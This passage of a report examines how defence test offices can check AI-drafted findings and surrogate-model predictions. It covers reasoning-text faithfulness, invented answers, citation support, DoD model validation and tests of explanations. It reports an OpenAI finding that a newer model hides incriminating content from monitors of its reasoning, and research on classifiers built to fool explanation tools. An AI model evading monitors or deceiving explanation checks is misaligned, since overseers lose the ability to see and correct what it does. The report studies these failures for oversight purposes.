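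Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that their developers have released for anyone to run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that wrong answer, and its reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the tests, and the scoring was more generous. A second scoring method gave 82.6% instead of 69.7% for the same 10,276 cases. A supplier who quotes a faithfulness percentage should therefore also state which hints and scoring method produced it.

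Young found that when the hint was that the model had already chosen an answer in an earlier conversation, the reasoning text acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any written hint. A verdict left over from an earlier draft is a similar kind of influence. Young's rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If drafting tools behave similarly, a reviewer who receives only the finished finding is less likely to see what influenced it than one who also receives the reasoning text.

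These were exam questions with misleading hints, so they may exaggerate the problem for ordinary work. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

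Hint tests are also becoming less informative because newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of cases, such as a patient's age and symptoms. Each model gave a verdict and an explanation. Other models then predicted its verdict on a slightly different case, both with and without the explanation. The score is

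gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The measured gains were between 11% and 37%. A model's explanations of its own verdicts helped slightly more than explanations from other models that had reached the same verdict, which suggests that they contain some information the other models lack.

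However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes, it chose to swerve. These short yes-or-no cases are more like classifying a breakdown from a repair record than writing a finding from a long report. Even so, the results are a good reason to read a model's rationales, though not to rely on any particular one.

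Another approach is to test whether the answer depends on the written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that fewer than 18% of the steps written by general-purpose models were necessary for their answers. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. An unnecessary step can still be correct and help a reviewer check the finding, but it isn't evidence of how the model reached its answer.

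A counterfactual explanation is easier to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own answer would change, and larger models succeeded much more often. The rationale for the desert finding might include the claim that a second breakdown would have reversed the verdict. A reviewer can change one breakdown to two in the source passage and run the model several times to see whether the verdict changes.

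Newer models may not produce more useful reasoning text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its reasoning text is less able to detect what it is doing. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. Those tests are very different from summarising a test report, but they are a reason not to assume that each new model will explain its assessments better than the last.

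An office may not be able to get better evidence from its supplier. Davies and Bearman explain that reasoning text can be unfaithful in several ways and no single test detects them all. For example, the text may justify an answer the model had already settled on, or the model may need to write the text to reach its answer even though the words don't describe the computation. They found that Anthropic and OpenAI report some faithfulness tests, Google DeepMind doesn't do so systematically, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set. For now, evaluators should use reasoning text for leads, such as an assumption to look up, and base their findings on something they can check.

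### Unsupported claims in long documents

Reviewers can check whether the documents support the draft. Roig's study of 35 openly available models comes closest to reviewing a test report, because the models had to answer questions from documents supplied in the prompt. Some questions were about things missing from the documents, so any specific answer was an invention. An acquisition equivalent would be to ask for a vehicle's Arctic availability when nobody had tested it in the Arctic.

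With about 32,000 tokens of documents, or perhaps 50 pages, the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of these trick questions, and other leading models did so for 5% to 7%. At 200,000 tokens, or roughly 300 pages, every model tested did so for more than 10%. Because these rates are for trick questions, they don't mean that one sentence in ten of a summary is false. The documents were also synthetic, only 11 of the models could handle the longest texts, and Roig works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses.

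A language model that is good at finding answers in documents can still invent them when the documents don't contain them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier study that used the same method, tested DeepSeek-V3 with 128,000 tokens of documents. The model answered 88.3% of questions correctly when the answer was in a single document, but it invented answers to 30.4% of the questions about items that weren't in the documents. An office that tested a drafting tool only on questions that the documents answer would miss this weakness.

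An office that wants a repeatable record would probably set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to zero. Roig found that this setting gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but that most models invented fewer answers at higher temperatures.

Onweller and colleagues evaluated the citations in reports that 14 models wrote from web research. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. More searching made the cited pages less likely to support the claims. When they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on this measure fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

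Reviewing a test report is easier in some respects, because the documents are fixed and someone has already judged them relevant. The scoring was also strict. A claim failed if the cited page contradicted it, did not mention it or left it uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. But a finding about a vehicle could easily have the same fault, with a working link to a relevant page that does not support the claim. A reviewer who opens page 41 and sees a table headed "Desert availability" may not check the number.

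A language model did the scoring, so the scores are themselves somewhat uncertain. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on 80 claims from AI-written reports with those of 15 experts. The model and the experts agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model rated the claim fully supported and the experts did not. An office that uses one model to check another's citations should expect it to miss some bad ones.

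Human checkers also miss errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes experts who checked numbers, tables and mathematics carefully but overlooked invented citations. The researchers think the experts were short of time and didn't know that models commonly invent references.

Bid evaluation resembles legal work more closely, because evaluators apply published criteria to a document. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) had a law graduate check every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam answers. For OpenAI's o3, 34.7% of the mentions were false. The share fell to 22.8% when the prompt included sample answers and the text of the relevant law. For Claude 3 Opus, it fell from 14.6% to 5.1%. Supplying the solicitation to a drafting tool should reduce false references, but evaluators would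 still need to look up each clause it mentions.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4o on marking written answers from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. Although the model had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave higher marks than the human committee and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had found. A tool that is equally lenient might rate a weak proposal as acceptable.

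Both legal studies used models that are now old, and this problem is likely to persist. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. Published error rates will then usually describe an earlier model than the one that drafted the finding. The newer model may well make fewer errors, but an office can confirm this only by testing the model on its own documents.

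### Tracing the desert finding

Suppose the vehicle from the suitability example spent 200 of its 1,000 trial hours in the desert and broke down there once, for 25 hours. Its desert availability was 200 ÷ 225, or 0.889. The draft finding has three citations, and a reviewer splits it into parts she can check separately.

| Part of the finding | Page | What the page contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
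| Measured figure: 0.889 | Test report, p. 41 | 200 hours of running, one breakdown, 25 hours of repair | Yes |
| Conditions: desert | Test report, p. 12 | Temperatures and dust levels that match the definition in the requirement | Yes |
| Threshold: 0.82 | Requirement, p. 7 | Availability of at least 0.82 in desert conditions | Yes |
| Inference: the vehicle meets the requirement | Test report, p. 41 | The same single trial and single breakdown | No |

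The instructions for the citation checker in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, would suit this work. The checker must preserve a claim's conditions, dates and denominators, and must count a source that supports only part of a claim as partial support. It may combine sources but may not supply a missing premise. It must also judge separately whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the claim is true. For example, if the draft had cited page 8 for the threshold, the citation would be wrong even though 0.82 is the right number.

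Every citation in the desert finding is correct, but the conclusion also assumes that 200 hours with one breakdown are enough to judge the vehicle. That assumption appears on none of the cited pages, and it is false. If breakdowns occur independently and each takes 25 hours to repair, the 95% confidence interval for the true availability runs from 0.59 to almost 1. A vehicle with a true availability of 0.75, well below the threshold, would have at most one breakdown in 200 hours about a quarter of the time. A second breakdown would have reduced the measured availability to 0.80 and reversed the finding. A single repair that took 44 hours instead of 25 would also have reversed it.

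The rest of the trial gives another reason for doubt. The vehicle broke down nine times in the other 800 hours, so its availability during those hours was 800 ÷ 1,025, or 0.78. It would be odd for a vehicle to be more reliable in the desert than elsewhere, so luck is a simpler explanation for the desert result. But a search for desert results might not have retrieved the pages on the rest of the trial, and the model would then have drafted its finding without them.

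The vehicle would have had to run for about 540 hours in the desert with only one breakdown to show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. Without such a trial, the evidence supports only this finding: "In one 200-hour desert trial, the vehicle broke down once and its availability was 0.889. The trial was too short to show whether it meets the requirement of 0.82." This is less convenient for an official who wants a verdict, but DOT&E's own evaluations quite often don't reach one either.

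The same method works for a bid, using pages from the proposal and the solicitation, except when the finding is that something is missing. If the finding is "The proposal contains no plan for desert maintenance", there is no page to cite. Before accepting it, a reviewer has to search the whole proposal for such a plan, including under other names such as "hot-weather support". In source selection, where the disputed White Sands finding arose, a bidder could lose the contract because something was wrongly reported as missing.

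## Checking the prediction and its explanation

A reviewer can check a citation by opening the page, but to check a predicted kill probability of 0.34 she needs evidence from firings and simulations. If the analysts also explain the prediction, she has to check separately whether the explanation is faithful, because either can be wrong when the other is right.

Suppose a surrogate model predicts that a fragment has a 0.34 chance of killing an armoured vehicle, and a long series of firings gives almost the same figure. A chart in the assessment attributes the prediction mostly to the armour's thickness. But the analyst made the chart from last year's version of the model, and the current version relies mostly on the fragment's speed. The prediction is right but the explanation is unfaithful, and an engineer who believed the explanation might order thicker armour for little benefit.

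Suppose the chart is faithful. The surrogate predicts 0.34 because the armour is thick, and the chart shows this. But the real vehicle has weak welds, the model has no input for weld quality, and the true probability is 0.60. The chart might prompt an engineer to ask about the welds, but its faithfulness is not evidence that 0.34 is right.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US Department of Defense (DoD) checks its models through verification, validation and accreditation. A DoD instruction that took effect in September 2024 defines verification as determining that a model accurately represents its developer's description and specifications (DoD, 2024). Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

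Verification should find the mistake if a programmer enters the mass of the charge in grams when a blast simulation expects kilograms. If the code is correct but treats a bolted hull as one solid piece, validation should show that the real hull behaves differently. The purpose matters for accreditation because an error can be harmless in one use and serious in another. A simulation that puts every kill probability 0.10 too low can still show which of two armour kits is better, but it can't show whether either kit meets a fixed limit.

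DoD sets stricter rules for models whose results are used in place of live data that operational or live-fire testing requires, in *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual in force since December 2024. The manual covers any mathematical or digital representation used in this way, which is broad enough to include a machine-learned surrogate. A surrogate that only helped to rank early designs would probably fall under the general instruction alone.

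Under the manual, nobody may validate a model with data used to create, fit or train it. The services' operational test agencies accredit models for operational testing, and the live-fire organisations accredit them for live-fire testing. These organisations must set the acceptance criteria at the beginning, including how much uncertainty they will tolerate. The model of the enemy's weapon needs a separate check, and under the general instruction the Defense Intelligence Agency is the final authority on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately.

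DOT&E reviews the validation plan for programmes on its oversight list. The plan must arrive at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the official model runs. Only DOT&E can waive the requirement to accredit the model before those runs. Most fast-track programmes aren't on the list, so they don't get this review.

These rules may soon change. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its testing policies by the end of the year, according to GAO. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no replacement for the manual's parent instruction, DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024).

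Neither the general instruction nor the manual sets a test for explanations of a model's output. A surrogate could therefore be accredited even if nobody had checked the attribution chart that came with it.

### An error budget for a prediction of 0.34

A surrogate approximates a simulation, which in turn approximates the real vehicle. Analysts have compared the simulation with shots at plates, components and sometimes whole vehicles. An error budget adds up the possible errors in both approximations.

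In an invented example, a vehicle's kill probability must not exceed 0.40, and the surrogate predicts 0.34. The analysts estimate that the surrogate may be 0.03 from the simulation and the simulation 0.05 from reality. If both errors make the vehicle look safer than it is, the true value is

0.34 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.42,

and the vehicle fails. The prediction seemed to leave a margin of 0.06, but the possible errors add up to 0.08.

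Analysts often combine independent errors by adding their squares instead. This gives √(0.03² + 0.05²), or 0.058, so the upper value is 0.398 and the vehicle just passes. The verdict therefore depends on the formula. Adding squares is reasonable for independent random errors, but hard to justify if the simulation leaves out fuel fires and is therefore too optimistic in every run. DoD's manual requires estimates of both statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, and systematic uncertainty, which doesn't. When a systematic error could reverse the verdict, an official should see the plain sum.

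Analysts can remove the surrogate's 0.03 by running the simulation itself on the disputed case, which may take a day. If the simulation gives 0.33, the upper value is 0.38 and the vehicle passes. If it gives 0.36, the upper value is 0.41 and the vehicle still does not pass. Analysts have little reason to rely on a surrogate for one close and important case when the slower model is available.

The simulation's 0.05 is much harder to establish. Testers would need about 345 comparable shots to measure a kill probability near 0.34 to within 0.05, at 95% confidence. No army will fire that many at complete vehicles, so engineers must estimate the figure from tests of the parts. The manual allows this where live data are scarce, if analysts also validate the connections between the parts.

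Small errors in the individual probabilities can add up, though. Suppose the simulation gives a fragment a 0.68 chance of perforating the armour and, if it does, a 0.50 chance of disabling something essential. The combined chance is 0.34. If each figure is 0.05 too low, the true combined chance is 0.73 × 0.55, or slightly over 0.40.

DoD's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends a single score from 0 to 9, the Model Validation Level. It combines how well the model agrees with the comparison data, how authoritative those data are, and how much of the intended use they cover. Expert judgement has an authority rating of 1, predictions from physics 2, live tests of the system 8 and real operations 9. A model can't score higher than the rating of its most authoritative comparison data, so a surrogate compared only with a physics simulation could score at most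 2, even if the match were perfect.

The part of the score that measures agreement needs care. If the model and the tests vary by the same amount, it reduces to

agreement = exp[−½(*d* ÷ *s*)²],

where *d* is the difference between the two averages and *s* is the standard deviation of the test results. Suppose a simulation predicts that a hull floor will bend by 12 centimetres and the tests average 11. With a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the agreement is 0.61. If both the tests and the simulation vary twice as much, it rises to 0.88, although the simulation's average is still a centimetre out. A reviewer should therefore ask for the difference in centimetres as well as the score.

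### What twenty shots can prove

Now suppose that testers fire 20 shots at the vehicle and none of them kills it. The true kill probability could still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, analysts look for the value at which 20 shots without a kill would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

The one-sided 95% upper bound is well below the limit of 0.40, so the vehicle passes. But the result also contradicts the surrogate's predicted kill probability of 0.34. If that prediction were correct, the chance of no kills in 20 shots would be about 0.02%.

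| Kills in 20 shots | 95% upper bound | Shown to be below 0.40? | Chance of this many kills or fewer if the true probability is 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | Yes | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.344 | Yes | 5% |
| 7 | 0.558 | No | 64% |

Seven kills would match the prediction almost exactly, but the true value could still be far above the limit. With four kills the upper bound is already 0.401, so the vehicle can pass only with three or fewer. If the surrogate is right, that will happen about one time in 20. Testers would need about 400 shots to have an 80% chance of showing that a true value of 0.34 is below 0.40. With so little margin, firing at vehicles can't settle whether the requirement is met, and improving the armour may be cheaper than proving that the existing armour is good enough.

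The calculation also assumes that the shots are independent and comparable. Suppose testers fired four shots at each of five vehicles, and the quality of each vehicle's welds determined all four of its results. The test would contain only five independent results, and with no kills the upper bound would be 0.45, above the limit. If half the shots used a lighter fragment than the requirement specifies, the bound of 0.139 would apply to that mixture and not to the heavier fragment alone.

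Testers could plan to stop early if the results are clear. For example, no kills in the first six shots would give an upper bound of 0.393. They have to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because checking after every shot raises the chance of passing by luck. DoD's guidebook notes that such sequential methods may reduce the amount of live data that validation needs.

Small tests can also make a poor model look acceptable. A common method assumes that the model and the tests agree, then looks for evidence against this. With five shots, it would detect only a very large disagreement, so "no significant difference" may simply reflect the small number of shots. With thousands of simulation runs and test results, a difference too small to affect anyone's safety can be statistically significant. The guidebook therefore treats the result as an aid to the decision and advises programmes to consider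 what size of difference would matter in practice.

When testers fire under many different conditions, each shot has its own predicted probability, and the model's calibration and discrimination both need checking. The model is well calibrated if, for example, events with a predicted probability of 40% happen about 40% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the cases in which the event happens than to those in which it doesn't. The guidebook uses an invented set of 23 results to show why both matter.

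The model in that set predicted 0.30 for three tests, and the event happened in one of them (33%). It predicted 0.60 for 14 tests, of which eight had the event (57%), and 0.90 for six, of which five did (83%). The calibration is good for so few tests. For discrimination, the guidebook compares every test in which the event happened with every test in which it didn't. The model ranked 56 of those 126 pairs correctly and 15 wrongly, and tied on the rest. Its score is therefore (56 − 15) ÷ 126, or 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

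The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the prediction and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The model scores 0.216 on these data, while predicting the overall rate of 61% for every test would score 0.238. The model is therefore only slightly better than using the overall rate, despite its good calibration. A model like this might be adequate for estimating losses across a whole fleet, but it would be a weak basis for choosing between two vehicles.

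### Where the evidence applies

These checks support a model only within its domain of validity. DoD's manual requires a validation plan to state the range of conditions that testers will cover and to describe any condition that they won't vary but that could significantly influence the results. Temperature would be such a condition if every firing took place in summer.

Software can warn an analyst when a new case is outside the range of the training data, but it has to check combinations of inputs as well as each input alone. Suppose that the fragments in the training data average 10 grams and 1,000 metres per second, with standard deviations of 4 grams and 200 metres per second. Heavier fragments tend to be slower, with a correlation of −0.8 between mass and speed. If a new fragment weighs 16 grams and travels at 1,300 metres per second, neither value is unusual on its own, but hardly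 any fragments in the data are both that heavy and that fast.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two inputs,

distance² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of standard deviations from each average and *ρ* is the correlation. The 16-gram fragment at 1,300 metres per second is 1.5 standard deviations above both averages, so its distance is 4.7. At 700 metres per second, the same fragment would have a distance of only 1.6. If the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, about one training case in 100 is more than 3.0 away, so an analyst should treat the fast fragment as unfamiliar.

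Some surrogates estimate their own uncertainty. For a simulation that always gives the same continuous output for the same inputs, the guidebook suggests a Gaussian process, which predicts a new case from its similarity to known ones. In the simplest version, with one known case, the standard deviation of the prediction at distance *r* is

*τ*√(1 − exp(−2*r*² ÷ *λ*)),

where *λ* sets how quickly similarity fades. The uncertainty is zero at the known case and grows with distance, but it never exceeds *τ*, which analysts usually estimate from the training data. If a much heavier fragment can reach the ammunition, and no training fragment could, the real error may be far larger than *τ*.

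Checking the inputs can't reveal a difference that they don't record. If the model takes only thickness and fragment type, the inputs don't distinguish a steel plate from a composite plate of the same thickness, so somebody who knows the vehicle has to notice the difference in material.

For an unfamiliar case, analysts can run the full simulation, and testers can fire a shot under those conditions. The manual also allows analysts to use physical law or other well-established knowledge to extend results to conditions without live data, as long as they understand the limitations and quantify the uncertainty. It says that missing live data may sometimes prevent accreditation for those conditions, and an official should be ready to accept that outcome.

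### Predictions recorded before the test

The ban on reusing training data doesn't stop analysts from choosing a model after they have seen the results. Suppose a supplier has ten versions of a model, each of which predicts at random whether a hull will survive. Each version has a 1 in 32 chance of being right about all five test hulls. If the predictions are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one version gets all five right, and the supplier could then present that version as having a perfect record.

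Recording the prediction before the test prevents this. The record should contain the model version, the exact inputs, the predicted probability with its uncertainty, and the result that would count as a failure. Someone outside the modelling team should hold the record until the test. If the testers then use a different fragment than planned, analysts can rerun the recorded version with the actual inputs, but they should report both predictions.

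The prediction also has to be precise enough that a test could show it to be wrong. For results that unfold over time, such as a flight path, DoD's guidebook advises against the common practice of checking whether one live result falls within the spread of the simulation's runs. A simulation with a wide enough spread would pass almost any such check, and a pass wouldn't show where the simulation is inaccurate or why.

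DoD's manual calls for a repeated cycle in which analysts predict, testers fire and analysts update the model. If analysts record their predictions, each expensive shot can test the current version of the model and then help to train the next. But the record then covers several versions. If analysts rebuild the model after the fifth shot, good predictions for the first five are weaker evidence about the version that the official will use.

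Outsiders have had fewer chances to compare predictions with results since DOT&E took its reports offline. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to the Pentagon in August 2026 that the public reports help ensure critical deficiencies get fixed (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Department officials can still keep a record of predictions, and the manual requires validation reports to track how well a model agrees with later live data.

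### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

None of this shows whether an attribution chart is faithful. Researchers have developed separate tests of faithfulness, many of them on image classifiers, but each can miss a bad explanation. The invented surrogate used earlier, which predicts 0.60 for a heavy fragment and thin armour, is small enough to show how that happens.

An input-removal test replaces inputs one at a time and checks whether those that an explanation ranks highest change the output most. In the example, the prediction is 0.60. Replacing the heavy fragment with a light one lowers it by 0.30, replacing the thin armour with standard armour lowers it by 0.25, and changing the vehicle's paint colour has no effect. A chart that ranks the fragment first therefore passes the test, while one that gives a large share to paint colour fails.

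The test can miss inputs that can substitute for each other. Suppose a model predicts a high kill probability whenever the fragment's mass or its diameter is large. When both are large, changing only one leaves the prediction the same, although the model uses both. The replacement can also create an impossible fragment, such as a heavy one with the diameter of a pellet, and the model's response to it may be meaningless. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by also removing the inputs from the training data and retraining the model. They found that several popular methods were no better than chance at identifying the important parts of an image. But retraining produces a new model, which will learn to use diameter if mass is missing, so it doesn't show what the original model relied on.

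A removal test is also partly circular when the explanation is a Shapley attribution, because that method works by replacing inputs with values from a reference case. A test with the same reference case would mostly confirm that the software calculated the attribution correctly. Analysts should run the test with realistic cases that the explanation didn't use.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced a model-randomisation test in 2018. They replaced the numbers an image classifier had learned with random ones, erasing its training, and checked whether the explanation changed. Some widely used explanation methods still produced almost the same picture, because they mainly traced the edges of objects in the image. If a damage map still highlights the vehicle's door after analysts randomise the model, it reflects the vehicle's shape rather than what the model learned.

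This test detects explanations that don't depend on the model, but one that depends on the model and describes it wrongly can still pass. So can an explanation made of random numbers, since it changes every time. The test is less useful for a surrogate with a few physical inputs than for images, because SHAP and LIME work from the model's outputs and their charts will nearly always change when the model does.

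Planting a known cause gives a more direct check. Analysts could add a meaningless test-range code to the training data, make it match the outcome, and retrain the surrogate. They would then confirm that changing the code changes the prediction. If it does, the model has learned to use the code, and a faithful chart should give it a large share. The 2025 audio experiment with planted coughs used this method.

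Analysts can make the same test harder by having the code match the outcome in only 80% or 60% of cases, which shows how strong a false pattern must be before the chart reveals it. For a small surrogate, this is probably the most informative of the tests because the analysts know part of the right answer. However, the model with the planted code isn't the one used in the assessment, and a method that finds an obvious false pattern may still miss one that nobody planted.

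Stability tests check whether a small change to the input changes the explanation much more than the prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in 2018 that popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, could give quite different explanations for nearly identical inputs. If a fragment's mass rises from 10.0 to 10.1 grams and the prediction hardly moves, but the armour's share falls from 0.10 to 0.02, a reviewer should ask why. The change may be justified, because if the model treats fragments above 10.05 grams differently, a faithful explanation has to change there too. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation useful, since a chart that never changed would be perfectly stable.

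Analysts should also repeat the calculation on the same case, because software often estimates Shapley shares from a random sample. For the invented surrogate, the exact shares are 0.225 for the fragment and 0.175 for the armour. If the software samples only ten random orders of switching the inputs, it will wrongly rank the armour first about 17% of the time, but with 100 orders it will almost never do so. Running the software several times takes little effort and shows whether the ranking depends mostly on which orders were sampled, though it can't reveal an error that occurs in every run.

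Finally, reviewers can compare explanation methods. Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular methods often disagree about which inputs matter most, and that practitioners had no principled way to resolve this. Shapley attribution and LIME gave different figures for the invented vehicle's armour, and both were correct. Disagreement is therefore a reason to ask what each chart measures, but it doesn't show that either is wrong.

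Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence, because the methods can share a flaw. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create, so both methods could produce explanations that hid the discrimination. A supplier could try the same trick to hide a surrogate's dependence on a dubious input. Reviewers who suspect this should change that input in real records and check whether the predictions change.

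### Testing explanations with people

Even a faithful explanation fails if its readers misunderstand it, and only a test with people can show whether they do. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* describes how a Pentagon-funded team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to count such tests. The team searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable AI in their titles or abstracts. A narrower search found 253 that also contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback".

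Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people and 109 had not. The headline figure of 0.7% is 128 ÷ 18,254.

That figure is probably too low. The team read only the 253 papers and counted all the others as having no human test. The published search terms also leave out "user study", a common name for such tests. The researchers argue that even a tenfold undercount would raise the rate to only 7%, but they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated an explanation with users. The reviews cover different sets of papers, so their results can't be combined into a single rate, but human tests are probably less rare than the title suggests. A firmer result is that 109 of 237 relevant papers, or 46%, used language that suggested human involvement without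 testing the explanation on anyone.

Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. In many papers, the participants were students, although the intended users were specialists such as pilots or doctors. Many tests consisted only of asking participants whether they found the explanation explainable, or of comparing it with an obviously bad one.

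A better test would be to show an armour engineer the explanation and ask her what the surrogate would predict for a changed vehicle. In the invented case, the right answer for a vehicle with standard armour is 0.35. An engineer who subtracted the armour's Shapley share of 0.175 from 0.60 would answer 0.425, even though she might well have told the researchers that the chart was clear.

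## How explanations change trust and reliance

An engineer can misread a chart and still feel that she understands it, and that feeling may lead her to trust the model more. To learn whether explanations help, an office therefore has to look at what reviewers do as well as what they believe.

Trusting a tool means believing it is usually right, which is different from trusting a particular result. An analyst who has seen a surrogate model match hundreds of firings at steel plates may trust the model and still doubt its prediction for a composite hull. Trust in the institution's decision matters most to people who never see the tool, such as the soldiers who will ride in the vehicle and the firms that lost the contract. They may trust a test office because it is independent and has reported bad news before, but they could lose that trust if they learned that nobody there could explain the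 result behind its verdict.

Reliance is what a person does with an output. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Reliance doesn't always follow trust, since an evaluator with a deadline tomorrow may accept a result she doubts.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of how people use explanations. It describes measures ranging from questionnaires about trust and satisfaction to records of accuracy and completion time. A supplier that reports only that reviewers found its explanations trustworthy has not measured reliance.

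### Why people accept or reject an opaque assessment

If an assessment comes without reasons, a reviewer may have no way to tell right results from wrong ones and has to treat them all alike. Suppose that 80 of 100 assessments are right, and that accepting a wrong one is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one. Accepting everything does 20*k* units of harm and rejecting everything does 80, so the reviewer should accept everything if *k* is below 4 and reject everything if it is above 4. Two sensible reviewers could therefore make opposite choices about the same unexplained results if one worries more about delay and the other more about the crew.

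People also tend to defer to machines even when they have evidence against the output, which psychologists call automation bias. Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models could encourage this in targeting because the models write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. They also expect operators to learn not to trust a model, and to bypass it in the field, if nobody has worked out how it fails. Their subject is military operations, but an evaluator could just as easily defer to a fluent draft finding or stop using the drafting tool.

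Finding one error can change a user's mind about every other result. Because people react strongly to seeing an algorithm make a mistake, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) gave participants no feedback in the main part of their experiments for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

Some of this reaction is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer thinks a tool is equally likely to have an error rate of 5% or 30%. If the first finding she checks is wrong, the chance that the tool has the higher rate rises from 50% to 86%, and the error rate she should expect rises from 17.5% to about 26%. If she had already checked ten findings and found them all right, the same error would leave her expecting a rate of only about 10.5%. A record of correct findings therefore limits how much one mistake should reduce her trust in the tool.

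Knowing what caused an error helps a reviewer judge which other findings to doubt. If the error came from a scanned table that had lost its column headings, she should doubt the other findings that used that table, and a record linking findings to their sources could list them. When nobody can say what went wrong, she has no good reason to confine her doubts to a few findings. A losing bidder who finds one invented page reference will presumably question the rest of the evaluation.

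### One hundred assessments with and without explanations

In an invented example, two groups of reviewers receive the same 100 AI-supported assessments, of which 80 are right. Only one group also receives explanations. Rejecting an assessment leads to the right decision only when the assessment is wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right assessments accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
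| Wrong assessments accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong assessments rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 76 |

Explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 72 to 76, but they also double the number of accepted errors. Their effect is mostly to make reviewers accept more assessments, whether right or wrong. Without explanations, reviewers accept 75% of the right assessments and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 80%, which amounts to 72 right assessments and 16 wrong ones. Someone who accepted 88 assessments at random would do only slightly worse, with about 70 right and 18 wrong.

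An official further up the chain sees only the accepted assessments. Without explanations, 8 of those 68 are wrong (12%). With explanations, 16 of 88 are wrong (18%), so she should trust an accepted assessment less, even though it now comes with reasons.

The total harm from mistakes is 20 + 8*k* without explanations and 8 + 16*k* with them, so explanations help only if *k* is below 1.5. For judgements about whether a hull protects its crew, a wrong acceptance is surely more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrong rejection, which usually means delay and more testing. Even if *k* is below 1.5, the army would do better to accept all 100 assessments, because 80 of them are right, so reviews with explanations are never the best option in this example.

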